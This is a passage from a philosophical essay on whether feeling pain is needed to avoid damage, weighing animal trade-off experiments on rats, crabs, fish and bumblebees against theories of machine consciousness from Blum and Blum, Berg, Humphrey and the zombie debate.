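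Brand's results fit this weaker conclusion better. The shocks presumably hurt, or at least felt unpleasant, but they still failed to protect the patients, who could switch them off. The penalty depended on the signal rather than the injury, so the patients had an incentive to turn off the sensors, as would an artificial agent built the same way.

A better test would be a device that acts for the wearer, as the prosthetic hand with the artificial reflex did. Doctors already protect insensitive feet more simply. HRSA, a US government health agency, bases its guidance on Brand's work and recommends treating ulcers on the sole with a cast or splint that takes the load off the foot. The cast protects the ulcer without any warning signal, though someone has to notice the ulcer first. A glove that loosened its wearer's grip whenever the pressure became dangerous would be closer to what Brand's patients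 needed. If it kept their hands safe, that would show that a warning doesn't have to be painful to prevent injury.

His patients also already had feelings. Someone who strongly wants to finish a job may not care much about a buzzer that only indicates damage. In a machine with no feelings, an unfelt damage signal would not have to compete with felt desires. So even on the first reading, the project supports only the claim that people rely on feeling. Brand was also hardly neutral, since he called himself "a lobbyist for pain", according to Christianity Today, and the evidence is his account of his own project, not a controlled trial.

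### When pain gets in the way

There is some evidence that pain distorts people's other choices, which it ought not to do if they rely on it to make good decisions. Pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and it can also affect how they choose between sums of money. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice*, applied painful heat to the forearms of 107 people while they made such choices. The participants took more risks in pain than without it when they stood to gain money, but not when they stood to lose money. Pain also made them more inclined to take a smaller sum immediately than to wait for a larger one.

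The effect may not last once the pain stops. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people on two days. Each day, they randomly assigned each person to a painfully cold stress test or a harmless substitute, followed by risky choices about money. The cold test did not change how people chose. However, it ended before they made their choices, so the experiment measured the effect of the remaining stress, not of pain itself.

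Haste may be right for someone whose hand is on a hot pan, and neither experiment asked people to avoid an injury. But the heat in Koppel and colleagues' experiment affected people's choices about money even though it was unrelated to the money. Koppel and colleagues suggest that pain made money more attractive, especially money available at once, because people wanted something to offset how bad they felt. This effect is a problem for the idea that felt valence is a common currency, since the value of one thing on a good scale shouldn't change because something unrelated hurts.

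## What do animals' choices between injury and reward show?

Several of the best-known experiments on pain in animals set something harmful against something the animal wants, and vary one or both. Since a rat can't say whether a drink was worth the cold it went through to get it, an experimenter can make the cold worse or the drink sweeter and see whether the rat still drinks as much.

Brown and Birch count the result as a motivational trade-off only if the animal itself balances its motives at the time. Zebra finch chicks don't meet this condition when they adjust their begging and growth to the temperature of the nest. They adjust because their parents' calls influenced their development in the egg, without weighing one motive against another.

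### Rats and goldfish

In an early experiment, Cabanac and his colleagues made rats cross a cold tunnel to reach food. The rats ate larger meals less often, so they faced the cold fewer times. In *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, Swiergiel and Cabanac (1988) made seven rats face −15 °C to get food, to see whether they would still adjust their eating to the food's energy content, as animals that eat freely tend to do.

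Balasko and Cabanac later let thirsty rats choose how much to drink. They varied the temperature of the tunnel the rats had to cross and the amount of saccharin in the drink. Each small increase in warmth or sweetness led the rats to drink a little more. Balasko and Cabanac could then predict how much a rat would drink at a combination of temperature and sweetness that was new to it.

Much earlier studies of electric shock and eating found a more abrupt pattern, in which one motive stopped mattering once the other was strong enough. A rule such as "never enter a tunnel below 5 °C" would also produce an abrupt change, so a gradual change suggests that the rats were weighing the cold against the sweetness. This is good evidence only if each rat's drinking changes gradually, because the average would also look smooth if each rat stopped drinking abruptly at a different temperature.

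Saccharin supplies no energy, so the sweeter drink was no more nourishing, and the rats put up with cold for its taste. This fits Cabanac's theory that pleasure guides their choices, but it fits equally well with an inherited value signal that responds to sweetness, whether or not the rats feel that signal.

Fish make similar choices. Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, reports that fish gave up chances to feed to avoid an electric shock, but weighed avoiding the shock against their need for food. Millsopp and Laming's work on goldfish is the standard example. In another experiment, fish weighed avoiding the shock against staying near a companion.

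### Crabs in good and bad shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available. Elwood and his colleagues used this habit to test how much a crab will give up to escape a shock. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews their experiments and work on other crustaceans.

In one experiment, Elwood and Mirjam Appel kept crabs in either a type of shell they prefer or a type they like less, and shocked them inside it every two seconds, raising the voltage each time. Most of the crabs got out, at an average of 17.7 volts from the preferred shells and 15.0 volts from the others.

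The type of shell might conceivably affect how much current reaches the crab, but an odour in the water is unlikely to. In another experiment, some crabs could smell a predator, some could smell a different animal and some were in water with no added odour. The voltage rose until the crab left its shell or the shock reached 25 volts. Of the crabs that smelled a predator, 41% left their shells, compared with 80% of those that smelled the other animal and 95% of those with no added odour.

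In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) found that a predator's odour affected how many shocked crabs left their shells, but not the voltage at which they left. Brown and Birch are therefore wrong to write that crabs needed a higher voltage to leave if they sensed a predator. A highly concentrated odour from a non-predator also kept crabs in their shells, so some of the effect may come from the strength of the smell rather than the danger.

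Appel and Elwood (2009), in *Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event*, recall that many crabs in an earlier study got out of their shells after a small shock. Some groomed their abdomens or moved away, but most of those that got out later returned to their shells.

Even shocked crabs that stayed in their shells behaved differently afterwards. When experimenters offered them a new shell 20 seconds after the last shock, they approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, probed it less and were more likely to move in. Another study found similar changes a day later. The shocks seem to have made the crabs value their old shells less.

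Shore crabs, which hide under rocks at low tide, can also weigh their memory of a shock against the light they are currently exposed to. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, put them in a tank with a dark shelter and a lit area. According to Elwood, crabs that had received a 12-volt shock in the shelter were less likely to go back in, but bright light made all the crabs more likely to enter.

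Shore crabs given two shelters, one of which gave shocks, learned after two trials to try the other. To do this, they had to overcome a strong tendency to return to the shelter they had used last. But when experimenters let them reach only one shelter at a time, the crabs did not learn which was dangerous, although they did get out of the one that gave shocks faster.

A general state of alarm can't easily explain all of this. It might explain why a shocked crab hurries into a new shell, but not why it switches from the dangerous shelter to the safe one. The place of the shock also matters, since crayfish shocked in the open later showed a stronger preference for dark places.

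### Bees at the hot feeder

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bumblebees one at a time. Each bee could visit four feeders. Two held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two, marked with a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. At first all four feeders were at room temperature. After a break, the experimenters heated the two that held 40% for every group to 55 °C.

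When all four feeders held 40% sucrose solution, the ten bees in that group at first took half their meals from each pair. After one pair was heated, its share fell to 30%, even though equally good food was 15 centimetres away. The heat therefore seems to have put the bees off only moderately, although Brown and Birch say that bees in this situation overwhelmingly chose the cool feeders.

The less sugar there was in the cool feeders, the more often the bees fed at the hot ones. The difference in sugar also affected their choices more when the better feeders were hot. This second result is the main statistical evidence for a trade-off, and it is fairly weak (p = 0.039, from 32 bees).

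The bees had apparently learned to tell from a feeder's colour or position whether it was worth visiting. A bee can't tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it, but the average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first foraging trip to 1.09 on the last.

Brown and Birch describe a follow-up in which Gibbons and colleagues left the feeders empty during the test. The bees still landed in the same pattern, so they can't have been responding to sugar in front of them. Only ten bees took part, and nobody has replicated much of the work on trade-offs, so relying heavily on this result would be unwise.

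### Is it more than a reflex?

If a response is a fixed reflex, the same heat or shock should produce it regardless of what else is at stake. The rats, crabs and bees did not behave like that. This counts against an old picture of insects as reflex machines, which owes much to the story of a digger wasp that keeps moving a cricket to the mouth of its nest every time an experimenter moves it away. (Some digger wasps turn out to be more flexible than the story suggests.)

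Brown and Birch think the evidence also makes it hard to maintain that insects see consciously but never feel good or bad. That conclusion seems too strong. The bees' choices show that insects evaluate their options, but someone who holds this view can say that the evaluation is unfelt.

Showing that a response isn't a fixed reflex still leaves many possible explanations. Elwood defines a reflex as a short-term reaction that takes no account of the animal's other needs. By that definition, the worm's retreat from a fructose barrier isn't a reflex either, since hunger changes it. Similarly, a good shell might raise the threshold at which a shocked crab leaves. A change in threshold is harder to use as an explanation for shore crabs and bees that act on memories.

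A brain can process a great deal unconsciously. Brown and Birch give the examples of the earliest stages of vision and the cerebellum's control of posture. In people, the brain can also regulate pain separately from the response to harm. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* notes that some studies have changed how much pain people reported without changing their reflexes, and others have done the reverse. So if a bee's brain makes it less averse to heat when the sugar is good, we can't infer that the heat hurts less, or that it hurts at all.

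A stronger appetite might also be mistaken for a feeling. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* discusses other experiments in which bumblebees were more ready to investigate ambiguous cues after receiving unexpected sugar. Some people interpreted this as a good mood, but the sugar may just have increased the bees' motivation to feed.

### Seven ways to choose a feeder

Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off, four of which involve feeling. Suppose a bee has learned that pink marks hot feeders with plenty of sugar and yellow marks cool ones with little. In this bee, the mechanisms would work roughly as follows.

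| Mechanism | Felt? | What happens in the bee | What we might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | yes | It considers how the heat and the sugar feel, along with anything else it knows | News that the heater is off changes its choice at once |
| Automatic affective competition | yes | It feels or remembers the heat and the sweetness together, and the stronger feeling determines what it does | Each extra degree of heat takes a little more sugar to offset |
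| Attention capture | yes | The two signals compete before either is conscious, and the bee feels only the winner | When the heat signal wins, the bee gets worse at other tasks |
| Affectively learned habits | yes, during learning | Heat and sweetness that it felt on earlier visits have made one colour attractive | It goes on visiting that colour for a while after conditions change |
| Unconscious capture | no | An unfelt sugar signal suppresses an unfelt heat signal, or the reverse | A hungrier bee tolerates more heat |
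| Unconsciously learned habits | no | Unfelt reward and damage signals have made one colour attractive | It goes on visiting that colour for a while after conditions change |
| Fixed decision rule | no | An inherited rule links particular inputs to a choice | It copes with warmth and sweetness but not with arbitrary colours |

The experiment is evidence against the simplest kind of fixed rule. The experimenters varied which colour marked the better feeders, so no inherited rule about pink or yellow could have worked. But a bee could still inherit a rule for comparing values it has learned.

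The follow-up with empty feeders fits learned habits particularly well. Insects do form lasting associations. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* describes fruit flies that still avoided an odour a day after it was paired once with electric shock. But the bees might instead have remembered how the heat and sugar felt and compared the two. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could let a bee discover that the heat was gone, without letting it feed, and see whether its next choice changed.

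That experiment might show whether the bee acts from habit, but not whether the heat hurt while the habit was forming, because habits learned from felt and unfelt signals lead to the same behaviour. It is nearly as hard to tell whether felt pain is capturing the bee's attention, because a strong unfelt signal could also take over most of a small brain and make the bee worse at other tasks.

A little arithmetic shows how easily an unfelt habit could produce the bees' choices. Imagine a program that learns a value for each colour, equal to the percentage of sugar minus a penalty of 8.5 if the feeder is hot. It then picks the 40% feeders with probability

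$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_{40} - V_{\text{alt}})/10}}$$

where $V_{40}$ is the value of the 40% feeders and $V_{\text{alt}}$ is the value of the alternative. If the two values are equal, $P$ is a half, and it rises towards 1 as $V_{40}$ pulls ahead. The penalty of 8.5 makes the program match the real bees' share of 0.3 when all the feeders hold 40%. The 10, which determines how random the choices are, is arbitrary.

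| Sugar in the alternative | Share for the 40% feeders, all cool | Share for the 40% feeders when hot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

As with the real bees, the program's share of visits to the 40% feeders falls as the alternative improves, and it falls further when the 40% feeders are hot. Bees may work quite differently from the program, but if the program feels nothing, a gradual trade-off based on learned colours can't by itself show that an animal feels something.

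### What would be better evidence?

Brown and Birch don't conclude that trade-offs are worthless as evidence. They think a trade-off says more about sentience if it has features such as these:

- The animal combines good and bad values with a representation of the world around it.
- It brings together information from several senses, or from different times.
- The trade-off interacts with attention and memory.
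- As the harmful stimulus gets stronger, a fast, centralised way of deciding takes over from slower or less centralised ones.

Hermit crabs show the first two features well. They judge a shell by its colour, fit, weight and size, using sight, touch or memory, and consider whether local predators crush or peel shells. So a crab that weighs a shock against its shell is using a fairly elaborate assessment of the shell. Brown and Birch think that the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features but not all, and that the worm's trade-offs have none.

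These features can reasonably raise our confidence that the animal feels pain, because they make it less likely that it is using something as simple as the worm's circuit, and they resemble what seems to happen in people who are in pain. But they don't exclude mechanisms that work without feeling. For example, a delivery robot could combine a camera, a map and a damage signal, and give priority to the damage signal when it was strong.

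Brown and Birch also suggest comparing present heat with remembered heat. If pain that an animal is feeling captures its attention more than pain it remembers, a bee standing on a hot surface might demand more sugar than one deciding from memory whether to land. For example, a bee might land on a hot feeder if it offers at least 20 percentage points more sugar than the alternative, but stay only if it offers at least 30 points more. At a difference of 25 points, it would land, then leave without feeding. Gibbons and colleagues counted such visits, but they report only the total across all feeders, which can't show whether bees demand more sugar once they feel the heat.

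Even if bees behaved like this, the result would be ambiguous. A hot surface excites the nociceptors and a memory of it doesn't, so the damage signal might be stronger on the feeder than before landing even if the bee felt nothing. Present pain isn't always more influential in people either. They sometimes choose a greater pain now over a smaller one later to avoid the dread of waiting.

Trout with acid in their lips rock from side to side and rub their lips on the gravel, and they do this much less if they also receive morphine. This doesn't establish that they feel pain, because a drug can reduce a response without reducing pain, as lidocaine does in the mimosa plant. Elwood describes shore crabs that went limp after a morphine injection and barely responded to anything. As they recovered, they were no readier than untreated crabs to enter a shelter where they had received shocks.

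A comparison between felt and unfelt motives in people would help most, since people can report what they feel. But researchers have no reliable way to separate the two. They can keep someone from consciously seeing a picture, but they can't yet give someone a motive that works like pain and be sure it is unfelt. Some doubt that unconscious states of this kind exist at all. Nobody knows how closely the ability to make trade-offs correlates across species with other possible signs of sentience, such as trace conditioning. Until researchers can link trade-offs to feeling in some such way, new experiments on crabs or bees can show more precisely how the animals choose, but not whether felt pain produced the choice.

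### Do fish have the right kind of brain?

The neuroscientist Brian Key argues from the structure of the brain that fish do not feel pain, and he thinks behaviour is the wrong evidence for deciding this (*Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, 2014).

1. Human pain depends on the cerebral cortex.
2. The cortex can support it because of how it is organised. It has separate regions for different functions, maps of the body's surface, several layers of cells, small repeated columns that run across the layers, and dense connections in both directions.
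3. A vertebrate can feel pain only if its brain has these features or something that does the same job. Birds qualify, because some regions of their brains act like layers of cortex.
4. The matching part of a fish's brain has no layers. It seems to process the senses diffusely, and nobody has found columns or detailed maps there.
5. So fish don't feel pain.

Key adds that fish can do much of what looks like pain behaviour without this part of the brain. Goldfish with no forebrain escape an electric shock as quickly as intact ones, and many fish without a forebrain can still learn to avoid a shock, though more slowly. He also points out that fish keep swimming against a current after losing part or all of the tail fin, though one might expect an animal in pain to rest.

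The argument about the tail fin is weak, because a fish that stopped swimming might starve or get eaten. Fish do change their behaviour after other injuries. Trout injected in the lips with acid or bee venom took longer to start eating again than trout injected with salt water. However, cod in a similar experiment didn't rub the injured spot.

Key's evidence about the brain is stronger, but it mostly concerns how the cortex distinguishes sensations. He doubts that a diffuse system could produce distinct feelings of heat, cutting or stabbing. He may be right, but an animal could feel bad without knowing exactly where or how. The German stroke patient who had an unpleasant feeling he couldn't identify seems to be an example. His case shows that a feeling can be unpleasant without much detail, but he still had most of his cortex, so it doesn't show that unpleasant feelings can occur without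 one.

Other researchers interpret the anatomy differently. *Fish welfare in a changing world* cites evidence that emotional states in fish rely partly on structures that share an evolutionary origin with the mammalian cortex. Key accepts that one part of the fish brain probably has this origin, but he denies that it is organised in the way pain requires. Merker, who locates basic experience in the upper brainstem, would reject the first step of Key's argument.

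If Key is right, goldfish weigh electric shocks against food without feeling anything, and that kind of trade-off doesn't require felt pain. If he is wrong, the goldfish may be feeling the shock, but we still wouldn't know whether the feeling determined their choice. A useful experiment would test whether goldfish without a forebrain still give up food to avoid a shock, and still accept a stronger shock when they are hungrier. Key limits his requirements to vertebrates, so we can't use his argument to decide whether crabs and bees, whose brains are organized differently, can feel pain.

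### Insects and robots

The biologist Shelley Adamo doubts that insects feel pain, partly because engineers can program robots to show many of the behaviours that people take as signs of pain. A robot can withdraw from damage, learn to avoid it and give up a reward because of it. If few people would say that the robot feels pain, the same behaviour in a bee is weak evidence that the bee feels pain.

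One reply is that the robot's behaviour has a different history. Someone who designs a robot to protect a damaged leg can copy what injured animals do, whereas the bee's behaviour evolved to keep it alive and its colony fed. The bee's nervous system is also made of the same kinds of cells as ours. This gives us some reason to take a bee's behaviour more seriously than a robot's as evidence of pain, though not a strong one, since the last common ancestor of bees and people had a far simpler brain than either.

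*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* noted that nobody had reported prolonged grooming of an injury in bees. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) have since reported that bumblebees protect themselves after harmful stimulation, in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*. Their finding removes one apparent difference between bees and animals that more people believe can feel pain. It doesn't answer Adamo, because an engineer could add the same behaviour to a robot.

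Adamo also argues that insects are unlikely to have evolved a felt signal if an unfelt one can protect them well enough, because the extra nervous tissue would be an especially heavy burden for such small animals.

This assumes that feeling needs extra circuits, as it might if pain depends on a special system that monitors the rest of the brain. But feeling may come with certain ways of combining and evaluating signals. If so, a bee that already combines signals about heat, colour and sugar in the right way would feel the heat without extra circuits, and its small brain would be evidence against feeling only if it were too small to do the evaluation.

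## Does the answer depend on what consciousness is?

Suppose engineers build a robot dog that avoids damage as well as a real dog does. It limps on a cracked leg, keeps away from the fire pit, crosses hot ash to reach a charged battery but not a flat one, and finds its own way out of a burning barn. The engineers can trace every signal in it, and they did not try to give it feelings. People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about whether the robot feels pain when the fire burns it.

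A functionalist may think that a robot that avoids damage feels pain if its parts are organised in the right way, while someone who ties feeling to living tissue may think that it doesn't. Others think that even an exact physical copy of a dog might feel nothing. If so, no behaviour logically requires feeling.

### Which organisation amounts to pain?

The essay *Function and Phenomenology* proposes that experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour. On this functionalist view, whether the robot's signals are felt doesn't depend on what its engineers intended, and calling the signals "purely functional" doesn't show that they are unfelt, because a feeling is itself a functional state.

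But a functionalist doesn't have to conclude that the robot feels pain. Two calculators can give the same answers even if one works them out and the other looks them up in a stored table. Similarly, two robots can escape from the same barn through quite different internal processes. To conclude that avoiding damage requires pain, a functionalist has to show that every system capable of the task has the organisation that amounts to pain, and whether that is true depends on which organisation that is.

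The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have a detailed proposal. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, describe a mathematical model called the Conscious Turing Machine. They base it partly on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many unconscious specialists share a kind of stage, and whatever is on the stage becomes available to all of them. Their machine has 2²⁴ processors, or about 17 million. If it controlled the robot dog, a burnt paw would have roughly these effects:

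1. A processor that detects the damage produces a message with a weight. The size of the weight reflects how important the message is, and its sign marks the news as good or bad.
2. The message competes with others for a stage that holds only one at a time. In a simple version, its chance of winning is proportional to the size of its weight. If the burn has a weight of −60, a nearby charger +25 and a loose screw −15, the burn has a 60% chance.
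3. The machine broadcasts the winning message to every processor at once.
4. If the weight is large enough, every processor has to interpret the message. If the weight is also negative, every processor has to spend as much time as it can on making it less negative, even at the expense of essential work.

This resembles the way severe pain takes over a person's mind. Blum and Blum think the machine experiences this takeover as painful, and they distinguish knowing about a pain from suffering it. If the machine's model of the world labels an injury as painful or as the machine's own, but not both, they say the machine has pain asymbolia.

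They assume, as what they call a working axiom, that interpreting a broadcast message evokes a subjective experience, and that the weight determines how intense and how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is. They then prove that the machine has a unified experience whenever it becomes aware of a message. The proof is valid, but it relies on the axiom's assumption that the machine has experiences. Without the axiom, the machine would send the same messages and protect its paw just as well.

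Blum and Blum (2021) argued in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* that even complete knowledge of the brain's circuitry couldn't explain how it generates pain. They hoped to find the explanation in the architecture, the inner language and the way the system learns, which could be the same in a computer as in a brain. But someone who thinks a full circuit diagram leaves pain unexplained can reasonably think the same about a full description of the architecture.

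Even if the axiom is true, it doesn't make feeling necessary for avoiding damage. Blum and Blum stress that the machine's feelings depend on what is "under the hood", not on its inputs and outputs. A robot dog with a different design might get out of the barn without broadcasting anything, and the axiom gives no reason to think it would feel the heat. Feeling would be necessary only if nothing could manage the task without such a broadcast, which Blum and Blum don't try to show.

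It is also unclear how much broadcasting is enough for consciousness. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It compares the reward from each reading with its usual level and broadcasts whichever differs most. If its light is slightly better than usual but its energy is far worse, it broadcasts the bad news about energy, which would count as pain. The robot uses these broadcasts to adjust its behaviour and can report them later from a log. Tomasik points out that it fits the rough outline of global workspace theory, although most people would deny that it is sentient. He thinks it is, to a very slight degree.

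Blum and Blum can reply that Tomasik's robot is too simple. Their machine also builds models of itself and its surroundings, and develops an inner language that combines sights, sounds and other sensations. A young machine that skins its knee would connect the new pain with earlier ones. These additions make the machine more like a person, but we would still need a reason to think that they make an unfelt signal felt.

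### Is feeling a prediction error?

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, identifies feeling with something much more common than a broadcast. He claims that felt valence is goal-relative prediction error, a measure of whether things have turned out better or worse than expected in relation to a goal. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learner needs to know more than the size of its mistake. If its output is off by 0.3, it still has to find out which way to adjust.
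2. So it needs a signal with a sign as well as a size.
3. Felt valence also has a sign and a size, depends on goals and drives learning.
4. If two things have the same structure and the same causal role, and no observation separates them, the best explanation is that they are one thing. Scientists accepted that heat is molecular motion on similar grounds.

The first two steps are right, since a learner that couldn't tell better from worse wouldn't know what to change. But two things can share a structure without being the same thing. A bank balance also has a sign and a size, and someone in debt can use it to learn better habits, but an overdraft isn't a feeling. The comparison with heat is also weaker than it looks, because molecular motion explains why heat melts ice and makes gases expand, whereas a signed error explains why an animal changes its behaviour but not why the error should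 hurt.

Berg replies that nobody can coherently describe the signal without the feeling. He argues that a system already has negative valence if it registers an outcome as bad for its goals and learns to avoid it. That is true if "valence" means a value signal. But the dispute is about whether the system also has felt valence, and using the same word for both doesn't settle that.

He also cites evidence from the human brain. In one experiment, people received the same painful heat and the same dose of a strong painkiller throughout. When they expected relief, the drug worked about twice as well, and when they expected the pain to get worse, it stopped working. This shows that expectations affect pain, but it is equally consistent with the brain's evaluation being the feeling or only causing it. And because everyone in these studies was conscious, the results can't show that the same evaluation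 would be enough for a machine to feel.

Some of the evidence seems to count against Berg. Animals with depleted dopamine, a chemical that carries prediction errors in the brain, stop seeking rewards but still react to them with apparent pleasure. Berg answers that wanting and liking involve two kinds of evaluation, each with its own feeling. He leaves open whether liking involves comparison with a goal. If it doesn't, some felt valence is not goal-relative prediction error.

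His theory also has trouble with pain that someone expects. The learner that walked down a corridor to a hot floor had come, by its third walk, to give the doorway a value of −10. When it then steps onto the floor and takes 10 points of damage, its prediction error is

$$\delta = -10 + 0 - (-10) = 0$$

If pain were this error, a fully expected burn wouldn't hurt, and the learner would suffer at the entrance to the corridor instead. Berg says that an agent can feel bad about a penalty it fully expected, because the penalty still thwarts one of its goals. That is surely true of people, who can brace for a dentist's drill and still feel pain. But then felt valence must be something other than the error, perhaps the distance between the outcome and the goal, and this learner doesn't use that distance to correct its predictions.

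### What would count as feeling?

Berg thinks thermostats lack consciousness because they evaluate without learning. He says the same of a system whose way of choosing no longer changes. But he thinks a simple program that learns from rewards has a minimal form of consciousness, and that training modern AI systems may involve experience on an enormous scale, much of it negative because the systems learn from their errors.

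Applying the conditions that Blum and Blum and Berg propose to some simple systems gives the following results.

| System | Enough for feeling on Blum and Blum's conditions? | Enough for feeling on Berg's? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no, it broadcasts nothing | no, it doesn't learn |
| Hot-strip planner with a fixed model | no, it broadcasts nothing | no, it doesn't learn |
| Learner that records the results of crossing the strip | no, it broadcasts nothing | yes, minimally |
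| Tomasik's three-sensor robot | probably not, it has no inner language | yes, minimally |
| Robot dog | only with the right inner workings | yes, if it learns |

On Berg's view, an agent feels something when it learns by getting burned, but not when it foresees the burn while planning. Farnsworth and Elwood hold nearly the opposite view, that pain is useful only to animals that choose by predicting outcomes. If Berg is right, learning to avoid danger requires feeling, but a dog that had already learned about fire and falls could in principle choose a way out of the barn without feeling anything.

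Berg's view probably counts too much as feeling. It implies that the learner at the hot strip, which only adjusts two stored numbers, feels something, and presumably that a rat's severed spinal cord does too. Berg compares our reluctance to accept such cases with people's past reluctance to call insects intelligent. But researchers could watch insects solve problems, and nobody has comparable evidence that the learner feels pain.

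Berg's view may also exclude some conscious pain. If a drug stopped someone from learning anything for an hour, a burn during that hour would presumably still hurt. Berg would have to say either that the burn didn't hurt or that some hidden learning was still going on.

### Does it matter what the dog is made of?

A computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything, however accurate it is, but a computer that adds two numbers really adds them. If feeling is like digestion, the robot dog might carry out every calculation in a real dog's brain and still feel nothing. If feeling is like addition, the right calculation is enough. The robot really does avoid damage, but we can't learn from this which comparison is better.

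Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025) warn in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* that researchers who look for human signs of consciousness, such as speech, may miss it in animals and overestimate it in machines. A language model can talk about having feelings even though it lacks a body's biological detail and has no evolutionary history. That is a good reason to distrust what machines say about themselves, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't feel. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain what the biology contributes.

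The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has tried to do this. His account in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) begins with simple animals that wriggled differently in response to light, salt or pressure.

1. As their lives became more complicated, they benefited from a record of what was happening to them. They got one by monitoring their own commands to wriggle.
2. Later, the outward wriggling was no longer useful, but the record was. The commands went to a map of the body inside the brain instead of to the muscles.
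3. This created a loop between the parts of the brain that control movement and those that sense the body.
4. Activity going round the loop could settle into complicated stable patterns, and these are what the animal experiences as sensations.

Humphrey suspects that only mammals and birds have such loops, because they are warm-blooded. Nerves conduct signals about 5% faster for each extra degree Celsius. Warming a body from 15 °C to 37 °C therefore makes signals travel about 2.9 times as fast (1.05²²), so a signal gets round the loop in about a third of the time and is more likely to keep going.

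He admits that his story can only be partly right, and calls it "something of a try-on". Even if it is right, it describes how feeling arose in animals and doesn't clearly rule out feeling in machines. Electronic signals can travel much faster than nerve signals, so an engineer could presumably give the robot dog a fast loop without giving it warm blood.

### If zombies are possible, does feeling do nothing?

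A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003), few people, if any, think zombies exist, but many think we can conceive of them, and some think they are possible. If they are possible, a zombie dog could jump from the hayloft and land exactly as a conscious dog would, so avoiding damage would not logically require feeling. Our robot dog would then be irrelevant, since even a perfect physical copy of a real dog might feel nothing.

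As with the replacement test, pain may do a job in a real dog even if an unfelt state could do the same job in another creature. *Zombies explained* (2000) defends this point against Dennett, arguing that someone can accept that unconscious functional duplicates are possible without accepting epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects.

A zombie dog, physically identical to a real dog but without feeling, is a harder case because it has no different part that could replace pain. If every movement of the real dog's paw has a complete physical cause, and the zombie has all the same physical causes, then pain seems to play no part in moving the paw. But this conclusion depends on the premise about complete physical causes as well as the possibility of zombies. A dualist who rejects that premise can hold that pain itself moves the real dog's paw, and that the zombie's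 paw moves for some other reason or for none.

In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger defend conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity people carry out consciously could in principle happen without consciousness. They discuss an objection from the philosopher Todd Moody, who imagined a planet of zombies that had never met a conscious being. Moody thought these zombies would never invent words such as "dream", and that this would reveal that they were zombies.

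Flanagan and Polger disagree. The zombies might notice that they sometimes walk into trees, and start using "seeing" to mean having their light detectors pointed the right way. If their speech centres were active while they recharged at night, they might report the results in the morning and call them dreams. A similar story seems possible for pain. Zombies might notice that after an injury they limp, snap at one another and can't concentrate, and agree to call this "being in pain".

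Flanagan and Polger accept that such a history is extremely unlikely, but an unlikely event can still be possible. Their example is the Pope and Mother Teresa picnicking on the moon within a month, which is unlikely but consistent with logic and the laws of nature. They think that intelligent zombies that behave as we do are also possible under the laws of nature as we know them. This claim is less secure than the claim that such zombies are logically possible, because nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule out a law connecting intelligent behaviour with feeling, even though no such law is known.

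They also insist that consciousness could be essential to our kind of intelligent life even if it isn't essential to intelligent life in general. They know of no good explanation for why consciousness evolved, and they consider that question at least as hard as how brains produce it.

### Fodor's doubt and Humphrey's answer

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that consciousness "seems to be among the chronically unemployed". He said that, as far as anybody knew, our minds could do everything just as well without it. Humphrey quotes this doubt and tries to answer it by arguing that people without sensations would lack a self.

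Humphrey bases his argument on blindsight. In the 1960s and 1970s he worked with Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex had been surgically removed. After seven years she could run around a room full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, but when she was upset she stumbled about as if blind. A man blinded in half his visual field by similar damage could guess where objects were in that half, but was astonished to be right and didn't regard the ability as his own. Humphrey concludes that if all our senses worked like this, we would have no sense of owning any experience. He thinks that once our ancestors had sensations, they began to matter to themselves, and then to understand what others were feeling.

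If this is right, feeling has some function other than avoiding damage. Humphrey thinks bees, frogs and octopuses have a global workspace that lets them compare options and make sensible decisions, although they feel nothing. He believes Helen may have had one too. In his old films she pauses at an obstacle, leans left and then right, and chooses a side. A man who lost his visual cortex on both sides said he had no visual sensations, yet he walked through a cluttered room and commented unprompted on what was there.

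Humphrey and the Blums therefore agree that a global workspace can help an animal choose, but disagree about whether it can be enough for feeling. They could still disagree about whether the fire hurt the robot dog, even if the dog had a workspace and all the abilities that come with it.

The evidence from blindsight is less direct than Humphrey's argument needs. Helen, a monkey, couldn't report whether she had visual sensations, so he assumes she had none, and he then extends the conclusion from sight in a monkey to pain in a frog. He also doesn't show that a self has to be felt. An animal with an unfelt model of itself might also treat its own survival as important and predict what others will do, so the replacement test is a problem for his view too. He would answer that such an animal wouldn't matter to itself in the way people matter to themselves.

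### Why do harmful things hurt?

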